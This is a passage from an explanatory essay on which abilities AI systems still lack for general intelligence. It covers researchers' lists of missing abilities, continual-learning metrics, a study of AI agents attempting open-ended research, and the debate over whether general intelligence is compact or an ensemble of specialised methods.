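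Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set out his list in the book *Human Compatible*. By cumulative learning he meant that a system should build on concepts it already has, so that it is "not always learning from scratch" (getAbstract, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*). LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave his four items in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave his in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*.

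Language appears on the first two lists but not the later ones. Training models to predict text produced it, without anything like the scripted Teacher, and produced other abilities too. That gives some reason to hope the remaining items will be solved the same way. But memory or cumulative learning appears on all four lists, and some form of planning appears on the last three.

Similar lists can also lead to opposite conclusions. Hassabis thinks AI needs "one or two more big breakthroughs", and he is sure that large models like today's will be a key component of the finished system. LeCun thinks such models are a dead end and that the missing abilities have to come from a different kind of system. Other sceptics list continual learning, hierarchical planning, data efficiency, generalisation, learning from video and reliability, and say each is an unsolved problem in basic science on which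 language models have made no progress. "No progress" is too strong, because models have become much better at puzzles designed to be new to them. But these sceptics are right that nobody can predict when scientific discoveries will be made from the number still needed.

Hassabis's forecasts show that the length of a list of missing abilities is a poor guide to the time needed. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away. In April he still named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. By October he expected AGI in two to three years, according to *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* in Mint.

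His definition of AGI also covers every cognitive ability that people have, up to inventing a theory like general relativity, and his list would not obviously supply all of that. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he suggested testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew by 1901 could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. A better memory might help, but many physicists in 1901 had excellent memories and did not make those discoveries. Either Hassabis expects creativity to emerge from the items on his list, or the list is missing at least one ability.

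### Planning and data efficiency

To work through such a list, an engineer needs an exact statement of each item and a way to score it. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that the field is short of both. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear framework for measuring progress, and Google DeepMind opened a public contest to build the missing tests.

Hierarchical planning means planning at several levels of detail. Someone flying to Lisbon plans to buy a ticket, pack and get to the airport, and only later works out which train door to use. Planning this way saves a lot of work. With ten possible actions at each step, there are $10^{20}$ different 20-step plans. If the planner knows three good intermediate goals, it can make four separate five-step plans and consider only $4\times10^5$ possibilities.

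A program can easily score a finished plan when somebody has specified the possible actions in advance. In one test question, the task is to plan a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, where a day of travel counts for both cities. The only direct flights are to and from London, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, so the order must be Reykjavik, London, Bucharest. OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for planning on questions like this.

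Russell had a harder problem in mind. An engineer can get a robot to learn to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head. Russell wanted the robot "to discover for itself that standing up is a thing", as The Next Web quotes him, because standing is useful in plans for many different goals. He considered this the most important step towards human-level AI. There is no agreed way to score it, because a new action is good if it proves useful later, in tasks the tester may not have thought of. Two researchers can therefore agree about what machines can do and still disagree about whether "planning" is solved.

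Data efficiency, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence, is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It seems easy to measure by giving two learners the same examples and seeing which improves faster. DeepMind's AlphaStar started learning the video game StarCraft II from 971,000 recorded human games, which at ten minutes each would take a person more than 18 years to watch nonstop.

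As with Chollet's measure, it is hard to decide how much earlier learning to count. GPT-3 could use an invented word after a single definition, but by Mahoney's estimate it had already been trained on more than a thousand times as much language as a person takes in over a lifetime.

Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he considered poor generalisation the most fundamental weakness of current models, citing their need for so much data as part of the evidence. He may be right that general intelligence requires better generalisation, but CompressARC showed that efficient learning isn't sufficient for general intelligence.

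### Continual learning

Language models mostly lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use without losing what one already knows. Developers train a model, stop adjusting its parameters and release it, so it is "kind of frozen", as Hassabis says in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

Developers could keep training a network continuously, but neural networks then tend to forget. A network stores everything it learns in the same set of numbers. When it learns a new task, training changes whichever numbers help with that task, including ones that an older task depends on. Without examples of the older task to correct those changes, the network can quickly lose the older skill. Researchers have known about this since the 1980s and call it catastrophic forgetting.

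To measure forgetting, they train a network on several tasks in a row and test it on all the earlier ones after each stage. Suppose it learns to recognise animals, then vehicles, then plants, with these made-up scores in per cent:

| After learning | Animals | Vehicles | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 90 | – | – |
| vehicles | 70 | 92 | – |
| plants | 55 | 80 | 91 |

David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed two scores for such a table in 2017. One is the average of the last row, which is 75.3 here. The other, called backward transfer, compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after the network learned it:

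$$\frac{(55-90)+(80-92)}{2}=-23.5$$

A negative number means forgetting, while a positive one would mean that learning later tasks had improved the network's performance on earlier ones, as learning algebra can improve someone's arithmetic.

Neither score is enough alone. A frozen model gets a perfect score for forgetting because it never learns anything new. The average is harder to game, but a program that stores every example and trains a new network from scratch after each task would do very well on it. In 2020 Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania tested an even cruder program, GDumb, which stored a balanced sample of the examples as they came in and trained a new network on that sample only at test time. It beat many specialised continual-learning methods on the benchmarks used to evaluate them.

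The problem and its score are both exact, but a system can do well without the ability people want. As with perfect chess, limiting memory and computing could repair the claim that doing well requires that ability. People can learn a new phone number without relearning everything they already know. But a developer with large data centres might accept retraining from scratch every night, and the result would be good enough for many purposes.

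Most current products save notes or past conversations and add the relevant parts to the model's input when needed, without changing the model itself. Hassabis called Google's version, released in January 2026, "baby steps" and said he wanted a technique that changes the model over time. He pointed out that AlphaZero did this in board games, but that nobody had made it work for large models in the messier real world.

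Letting models keep notes has had mixed results. GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar video games in September 2026 when it could keep its notes and reasoning from move to move. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times. The models could write down what they had learned after each game but didn't improve. Storing lessons helps little if they are the wrong lessons, so a better memory may not fix that failure.

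### Scoring ten abilities

The most systematic attempt to find out which abilities AI lacks is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which starts from tests for people. Its 33 authors include Szegedy, who had proposed mathematics as the route to general intelligence. The paper defines AGI as an AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

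| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored nothing for storing new memories. A friend could answer the questions, such as what the main conflict was in a film they watched last weekend. A model might answer correctly if its software shows it a record of the earlier conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a workaround that hides the weakness. They argue that it becomes expensive and unreliable once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

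The total depends heavily on how one combines the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting reduces intelligence to a checklist on which speed can make up for having no memory. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend looking at the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the plain average and proposes a measure that rewards balance across abilities.

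The ten scores could instead be combined using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Giving GPT-5 a perfect long-term memory would raise its score from 57% to 67% on the plain average, but from 0% to 61% on the geometric mean. Someone who thinks that one missing ability is holding back all the others is in effect using something like the geometric mean. We can't determine from the test results which average is right, because they don't include a model with the memory added.

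The list of abilities may also have gaps. Psychologists found these ten by looking at differences between people, so their method can miss anything that nearly everyone does equally well. Almost any adult would notice after a while that they had been working on the wrong problem, and a test of that would be useless for ranking applicants to a university. It might be very useful for testing a machine. (Whether the ten abilities share one underlying cause is a separate dispute.)

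The whole test is not a simply defined problem either. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they leave people to choose the best available tests and judge the answers, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. They deliberately left this open because developers can train a model to pass any fixed set of questions.

### Dozens of parts

Even a list of ten abilities is short compared with the one in *AI-GAs* (2019) by Jeff Clune, then a researcher at Uber and the University of Wyoming. Clune describes what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers first invent all the parts of an intelligent machine and then put them together. His "very partial" list of possible parts has nearly 60 entries. Continual learning, planning and methods for hierarchical action are each a single entry, alongside attention mechanisms, curiosity, causal reasoning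 and many technical devices for training networks.

Clune thinks the second phase, assembling the parts, could be as hard as the first, because a part may work well with some parts and badly with others. If a machine has 58 parts and each comes in only two versions, there are about $3\times10^{17}$ ways to build it. When the machine fails, its designers have to work out which part to change, and many of the parts will be networks that nobody fully understands. The most ambitious combinations he knew of had about six to thirteen parts. He also doubts that research groups, which earn credit by publishing separate papers, would take on an assembly job that might need an effort like the Apollo programme.

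The manual approach has since done better than this suggests. Large language models use only some of the items on Clune's list, and developers got broad abilities from them without first building separate modules for translation, arithmetic and common sense. But this also fits the historical trend that Clune relied on, in which learning replaces things that people had designed. In computer vision, researchers first programmed whole systems by hand, then designed only the features, such as edge detectors, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything from the images.

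Clune would extend this to the design of the learner itself. He proposes an AI-generating algorithm that would search for the network's architecture, its learning procedure, and the environments it learns in. An outer loop would try different learners and keep those that learn best, while an inner loop would train each one. In POET, an early experiment Clune worked on, a program generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Sometimes the best walker on one course had been trained on another.

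Clune's main evidence is that evolution, a simple process, has already produced general intelligence this way. But evolution used what he calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", and as with reward, our own existence is weak evidence of how easily such a process succeeds. He considers the environments the hardest and least studied of the three. His proposal doesn't require a list of the missing abilities, but somebody still has to say what makes an environment good for developing general intelligence. The scoring rule "learns quickly in many environments" is short only if the set of environments already exists.

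### Agents that do AI research

A more direct way to have machines find the missing parts is to give the job to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, search the web and work for days without supervision. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do this kind of open-ended research, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the results.

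Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Most of the twelve study collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected technical errors to stop the agents.

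The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them as soon as a test failed, and settled for something less interesting. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and chose its method after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, decided to write a paper arguing that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

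These failures could come from a missing ability or from unreliability, where a system can do something but often doesn't. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also failed, so there were three full runs. Three failures alone are too few to rule out unreliability, because an agent that succeeded one time in ten would fail all three runs about 73% of the time.

These agents made nearly the same mistakes in every run, including the one with another company's model, whereas unreliable systems usually fail in different ways on different attempts. The one exception was that GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget in two days. More time or another attempt would probably not have helped much, because the agents weren't using the time they had.

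Some of the mistakes fit the short lists. The agents forgot instructions as their working history grew, and both papers went over the conference's page limit. Better memory might fix that, but it is less clear that it would fix their poor judgement of when evidence is strong enough. The missing ability is also far from a simply defined problem, because Kirgis and colleagues disagree about what it was. Some call it creativity, and others think the agents became locked into an early belief.

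The agents seem to have had one important ability that they didn't use to improve their research. Each could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. These reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. One pointed out, as Nguyen did, that failing with six hand-designed measures didn't show that no measure would work. The agent added qualifications to the text but never changed its research plan in response to the criticism, even though both the criticism and its engineering were competent. This looks more like Clune's problem of getting the parts to work together than like a missing part.

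These results warrant caution. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two questions can't represent a whole field. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that several members of the core team had publicly argued that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves rapidly into superintelligence. They plan to repeat the study with stronger models.

They also point out that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as the reward for training better researchers, which would bring open-ended research much closer to a simply defined problem. But the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and neither paper deserved acceptance, so the reviewer may reject everything. To find out, someone would have to show it good papers as well.

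## One general method or many specialised ones

Mikolov's list of missing abilities had two items and Clune's had nearly sixty, partly because researchers disagree about what general intelligence consists of. If it comes mostly from one general method, engineers may only need to find that method, and a machine might learn it by solving a single good problem. If general intelligence combines many specialised methods, a problem has to exercise nearly all of them to produce it.

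### What the two views predict

The forum essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes both positions. On the compact view, some method that is not a bundle of narrower ones works efficiently on most real-world problems. On the ensemble view, no such method exists, or any that does is hopelessly inefficient, so a generally intelligent system picks or makes a narrow method for each kind of problem and combines the results. A short description isn't enough to make a method compact in this sense. The essay doesn't count AIXI as compact, even though its formula takes up one line.

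*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can also drive to places she has never been, avoid traffic and even help to design the streets of another town.

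The two views differ on how much learning carries over between subjects. Suppose a system divides 100 hours of practice equally among ten subjects. If nothing carries over, the system has 10 hours of practice in each subject. If half of what it learns in each subject carries over to every other, it has the equivalent of 55 hours in each.

The two views also differ on how much one good idea improves a system. Suppose a researcher makes a method 20% better. On the compact view, a system that uses the method gets better at everything. In an ensemble of 100 equally important methods, the average improvement is only 0.2%, so it takes about a hundred such ideas to match the improvement under the compact view. People who expect AI to improve very suddenly therefore tend to hold something like the compact view.

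Some failures of transfer are compatible with either view. As one reply to the essay points out, getting good at chess partly involves learning about particular arrangements of pieces, and that knowledge doesn't help in Go, even if someone learned both games by the same method.

### A simple learner with a complicated product

The same reply describes a third possibility, in which a system makes specialised methods as it needs them instead of relying on one general method or a fixed set. AlphaZero's learning algorithm did this for board games, producing separate specialists for chess, shogi and Go. Large language models may be another example, since a bare-bones version of the training program takes a few hundred lines of code, while the model it produces may contain hundreds of billions of numbers.

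Both sides can claim this intermediate view. Defenders of the compact view can point to the learner, one short method that works on many subjects, and defenders of the ensemble view can point to the learned model, which may contain thousands of separate tricks. The essay's author answered the reply by saying that the ensemble view was mostly meant to cover such systems.

The two descriptions still lead to different predictions about what particular improvements will do. A better learner will pick up every new subject faster, whereas a better chess specialist will only play better chess. According to the essay, improving a single universal method would make a system more accurate in every subject it already knows, but improving the learner would not.

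### A few insights or a lot of content

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected their exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected that at some point one AI would become far more capable than anything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought this very unlikely. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he predicted that the broad abilities of future machines would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with new designs adding little. According to the wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence*, he thought they mainly disagreed about how many key insights a generally capable machine needs and how much each contributes.

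Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which Doug Lenat's team wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form a computer could use. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson agreed that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until machines knew enough to read and learn for themselves.

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go program yet, using one neural network where the previous version had used two. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, because a simple design had beaten programs with more parts. Hanson replied that one narrow system with a simple design is weak evidence of how complicated a broad system must be.

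GPT-3 is a better test by Hanson's standard, because its abilities are broad. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, thought much of it applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. They had a simple, standard design and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs. But GPT-3 also needed an enormous amount of text, which is content in Hanson's sense. Hanson seems to have been right that content matters but wrong about how machines would acquire it, since GPT-3 learned it from text rather than from hand-written knowledge like Cyc's.

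*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the predictions both men made along the way, put Hanson slightly ahead, but the result depends on how one interprets him. One commenter on the essay took Hanson to mean that each skill would need its own engineering, and thought this implied that deep learning couldn't work.

It is also hard to say what counts as one insight. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to long written reasoning in 2024. Counting only landmarks gives a handful of insights, which fits Yudkowsky's view, while counting every useful change to the data, chips and training methods gives thousands, which fits Hanson's. In his 2016 post *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson suggested settling the matter by compiling a dataset of software projects and checking whether progress in AI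 comes in larger jumps than progress in other software.

### An undiscovered core

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a recent version of the compact view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet and that large language models lack. He thinks their developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

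Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in the genome, and it changed relatively little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. A person can also learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without anybody redesigning their brain. Byrnes expects a machine with the same core to do the same.

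If he is right, a single discovery would matter a great deal. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, and that going from the first impressive system of this kind to one far beyond human ability would take at most about 30 person-years of research. He also believes that language models will never get there, though he says he does not argue for this in the essay.

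A natural objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can take a long time to find, as wheels on suitcases did. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize, and its proof may turn out to be short. These examples show that a simple core could remain undiscovered, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

The brain is better evidence, but it is not enough to establish Byrnes's claim. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and have farmed for only about the last 12,000. Early humans presumably had much the same core but did not build rockets. Later generations were larger, lived in different conditions and, above all, started with far more knowledge, the kind of content Hanson had in mind.

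Byrnes can answer that people produced that content themselves. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn created a new sign language with its own grammar. A language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it. So the brain can generate some of what language models have to be given, but generating science took many brains and a very long time.

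### Are people general at all?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. On a podcast, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people are highly specialised but don't notice it, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He pointed out that people are terrible at chess compared with machines because they can't remember enough lines of play.

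Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said the brain's design could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people could invent chess and build airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

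LeCun has a counting argument for his side. An optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible signals, and therefore

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

ways to sort the signals into two groups. A brain with $10^{14}$ connections, each storing 32 bits, has at most $2^{3.2\times10^{15}}$ different states. That number is huge, but it is a vanishingly small fraction of the number of ways to sort the signals, so a brain can learn almost none of them.

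LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it would make any machine that people could build count as specialised, and almost all of those sortings are noise that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis's argument is too generous, because it would make every computer count as general. A home computer from 1980 could also compute anything computable, given enough time and memory, and it had no general intelligence. Neither argument distinguishes a person from Deep Blue, but comparing how many useful things each can learn in a reasonable time easily does.

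LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply to Hassabis that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, so what they could learn without those limits is irrelevant. They propose a different goal for AI research: a system that can adapt to outperform people at any human task and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

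This is close to what other researchers call general intelligence in a learner, so part of the dispute is about the word "general". The researchers also disagree about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues think we should use different AI systems to predict the shapes of proteins and to fold laundry. A system with limited resources has less for each task when it works on more of them. Training on one task can also make a network worse at another when both need the same parameters, which researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein shapes with a design and training aimed at that one problem.

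The argument about resources is strongest if little carries over between tasks, but on the compact view much does. Even in the example with ten subjects, where half of everything carries over, a specialist who spends all 100 hours on one subject will be ahead in it. That is a good reason to build specialists for important jobs, but it doesn't show that a broad system is impossible or must be an ensemble.

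### Evidence from brains

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, looks much the same in areas that deal with sight, sound or movement. It has about six layers of cells, and similar small units repeat across it. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the idea that the cortex runs one learning algorithm to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery of this uniformity. The opposing hypothesis, evolved modularity, is that evolution built many special-purpose mechanisms and that learning mostly adjusts them.

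Rewiring experiments support the idea of a single learning algorithm. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets reacted to light as something they saw. In people born blind, the visual cortex is used for other tasks, such as reading braille.

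Damage to one small region of the brain can leave an adult unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects. In a much rarer condition, people recognise faces but not objects. A single method for recognising everything should not fail so selectively. Even the face system becomes narrower with experience. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* treats this as strong evidence against a fully general method.

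Yet a specialised region in an adult need not have started out specialised. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing any faces did not develop the usual face regions, but did develop regions for hands. Reading is an even clearer case. Literate people have a region that responds especially to written words, but writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people's ancestors could not read until recently, so evolution can't have built a mechanism for reading.

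Inherited structure still matters. The reading region develops in about the same place in different people, probably because of its existing connections to areas for vision and language. In the ferrets, the redirected signals produced a less orderly map than the one in a normal visual cortex. The cortex also isn't perfectly uniform, since anatomists divide it into dozens of areas by differences in their cells. For memory and movement, it depends on very different structures elsewhere in the brain.

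The size of the genome doesn't settle the question either, because it rules out a brain that is fully specified in advance but leaves room for many inherited methods. According to *Secret sauce for intelligence*, the genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of which has nothing to do with the brain. A brain has around $10^{14}$ connections, so the genome cannot specify each one, and growth and learning must determine most of them. But a thousand specialised programs of 10 kilobytes each would take up only 10 megabytes.

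The evidence as a whole best fits the intermediate view, in which specialised parts develop from a flexible learner that inherits some guidance about what to connect to what. The evidence doesn't show how much of human generality comes from the learner and how much from the guidance.

### A general factor

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Suppose many people take four tests, and the scores have these made-up correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

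| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Four numbers reproduce the whole pattern: 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. Multiplying any two gives the correlation between those tests, such as $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ for vocabulary and arithmetic. The table therefore looks as if each test partly measures one hidden quantity, which psychologists call the general factor, or *g*. The squares of the four numbers, known as the tests' loadings on *g*, average 0.575, so the factor accounts for 57.5% of the variation in scores. In real tests of people, the figure is usually between 40% and 50%.

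Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models by treating each model like a person taking tests. In 2023 David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and reported that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied about 100 models and found that one dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three together accounted for about 97%.

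Some analyses find more than a single general factor. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted the results better than one. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that, after accounting for the general factor, models differed most in how far they were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at images and mathematics. He called this "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

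### Why a general factor does not show one method

A general factor describes differences between models, and those differences may have a cause other than a shared method. Towns with more dentists also tend to have more restaurants, because larger populations support more of both.

Size could have the same effect on models. Suppose mathematics and translation use completely separate parts of each model, and developers enlarge both parts whenever they have more money. Suppose also that each score is the sum of a contribution from the model's size and an independent contribution specific to that skill, and that size contributes four times as much variance. The correlation between mathematics and translation scores will then be $4/(4+1)=0.8$ across all models, but zero among models of the same size.

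Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between the number of parameters and the general factor, so parameter count alone accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in that factor. But models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data, and better data can improve performance in many subjects at once. Many entries on public leaderboards are also modified copies of the same few models, so 1,232 entries amount to far fewer independent cases. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models trained in similar ways, the main dimensions rose steadily with the amount of computation used in training.

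Psychologists have a different explanation that also needs no single method. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the mutualism model, in which separate abilities help each other grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child follow arithmetic lessons, and arithmetic helps the child understand more of what they read. For two abilities, the levels they eventually reach satisfy

$$x_1=K_1+m\,x_2,\qquad x_2=K_2+m\,x_1.$$

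Here $K$ is the level each ability would reach without help and $m$ is the strength of the help. Let $m$ be 0.3. A child with $K=10$ for both abilities reaches 14.3 in both. If $K$ for vocabulary is 16 instead, vocabulary reaches 20.9, and arithmetic also rises, to 16.3. Across many children, even if the two values of $K$ are unrelated and vary equally, the final scores will have a correlation of

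$$\frac{2m}{1+m^2}\approx0.55.$$

The result looks like a general factor, although the model contains only two separate abilities. Something similar could happen in a language model, since learning English makes it easier to learn from a chemistry textbook.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to change one ability and see what happens to the others. If the abilities share a method, improving it should help all of them at once. Under mutualism, improving one ability should help the others only with further learning. If shared size and data explain the whole correlation, improving mathematics should not help any other ability.

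Huan and colleagues' experiment with mathematics training is one such test. Reinforcement may have helped in other subjects by strengthening a skill they share with mathematics, such as checking one's steps. But training by imitation harmed performance elsewhere, which shows that a model can get much better at mathematics without getting better at everything.

Researchers have also looked inside models, with mixed results. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that one of the company's Claude models used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that it shared more of them between languages than a smaller model did. This seems to fit the compact view. But the same model added 36 and 59 by combining one process that estimated the total with another that worked out the last digit, which looks like an ensemble.

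Some models also divide their parameters into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that breadth requires specialisation. But when the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no clear division of labour by subject. Each expert handled a very similar share of the tokens in biology papers and in philosophy papers.

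### What each claim needs

The requirement claim, that only general intelligence can solve a given problem, doesn't depend on either view. Even if one general method exists, a narrow method may solve the same problem, as Deep Blue's search did for chess. The views differ on how varied a problem must be before general intelligence is the best way to solve it. On the compact view, a moderately varied problem might be enough, because one general method could take fewer resources than a dozen narrow ones, whereas on the ensemble view the problem has to be nearly as varied as general intelligence.

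The transfer claim depends heavily on the compact view when the problem is narrow, because practice at chess or theorem proving could produce general ability only if it built a method that also works elsewhere. For a broad problem such as predicting human text, transfer is possible on either view, since predicting the text requires many different methods. On the intermediate view, transfer depends on whether training also produces a model that learns well, as it did with GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples.

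The feasibility claim, that people can solve the problem with realistic methods and resources, doesn't follow from either view. If the compact view is right, there is less to find, but the compact method may be as hard to find as a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Training may also fail to reach it if the hard-paths hypothesis is right. If the ensemble view is right, each part may be easy to build or learn, but there may be hundreds of parts, and they still have to work together.
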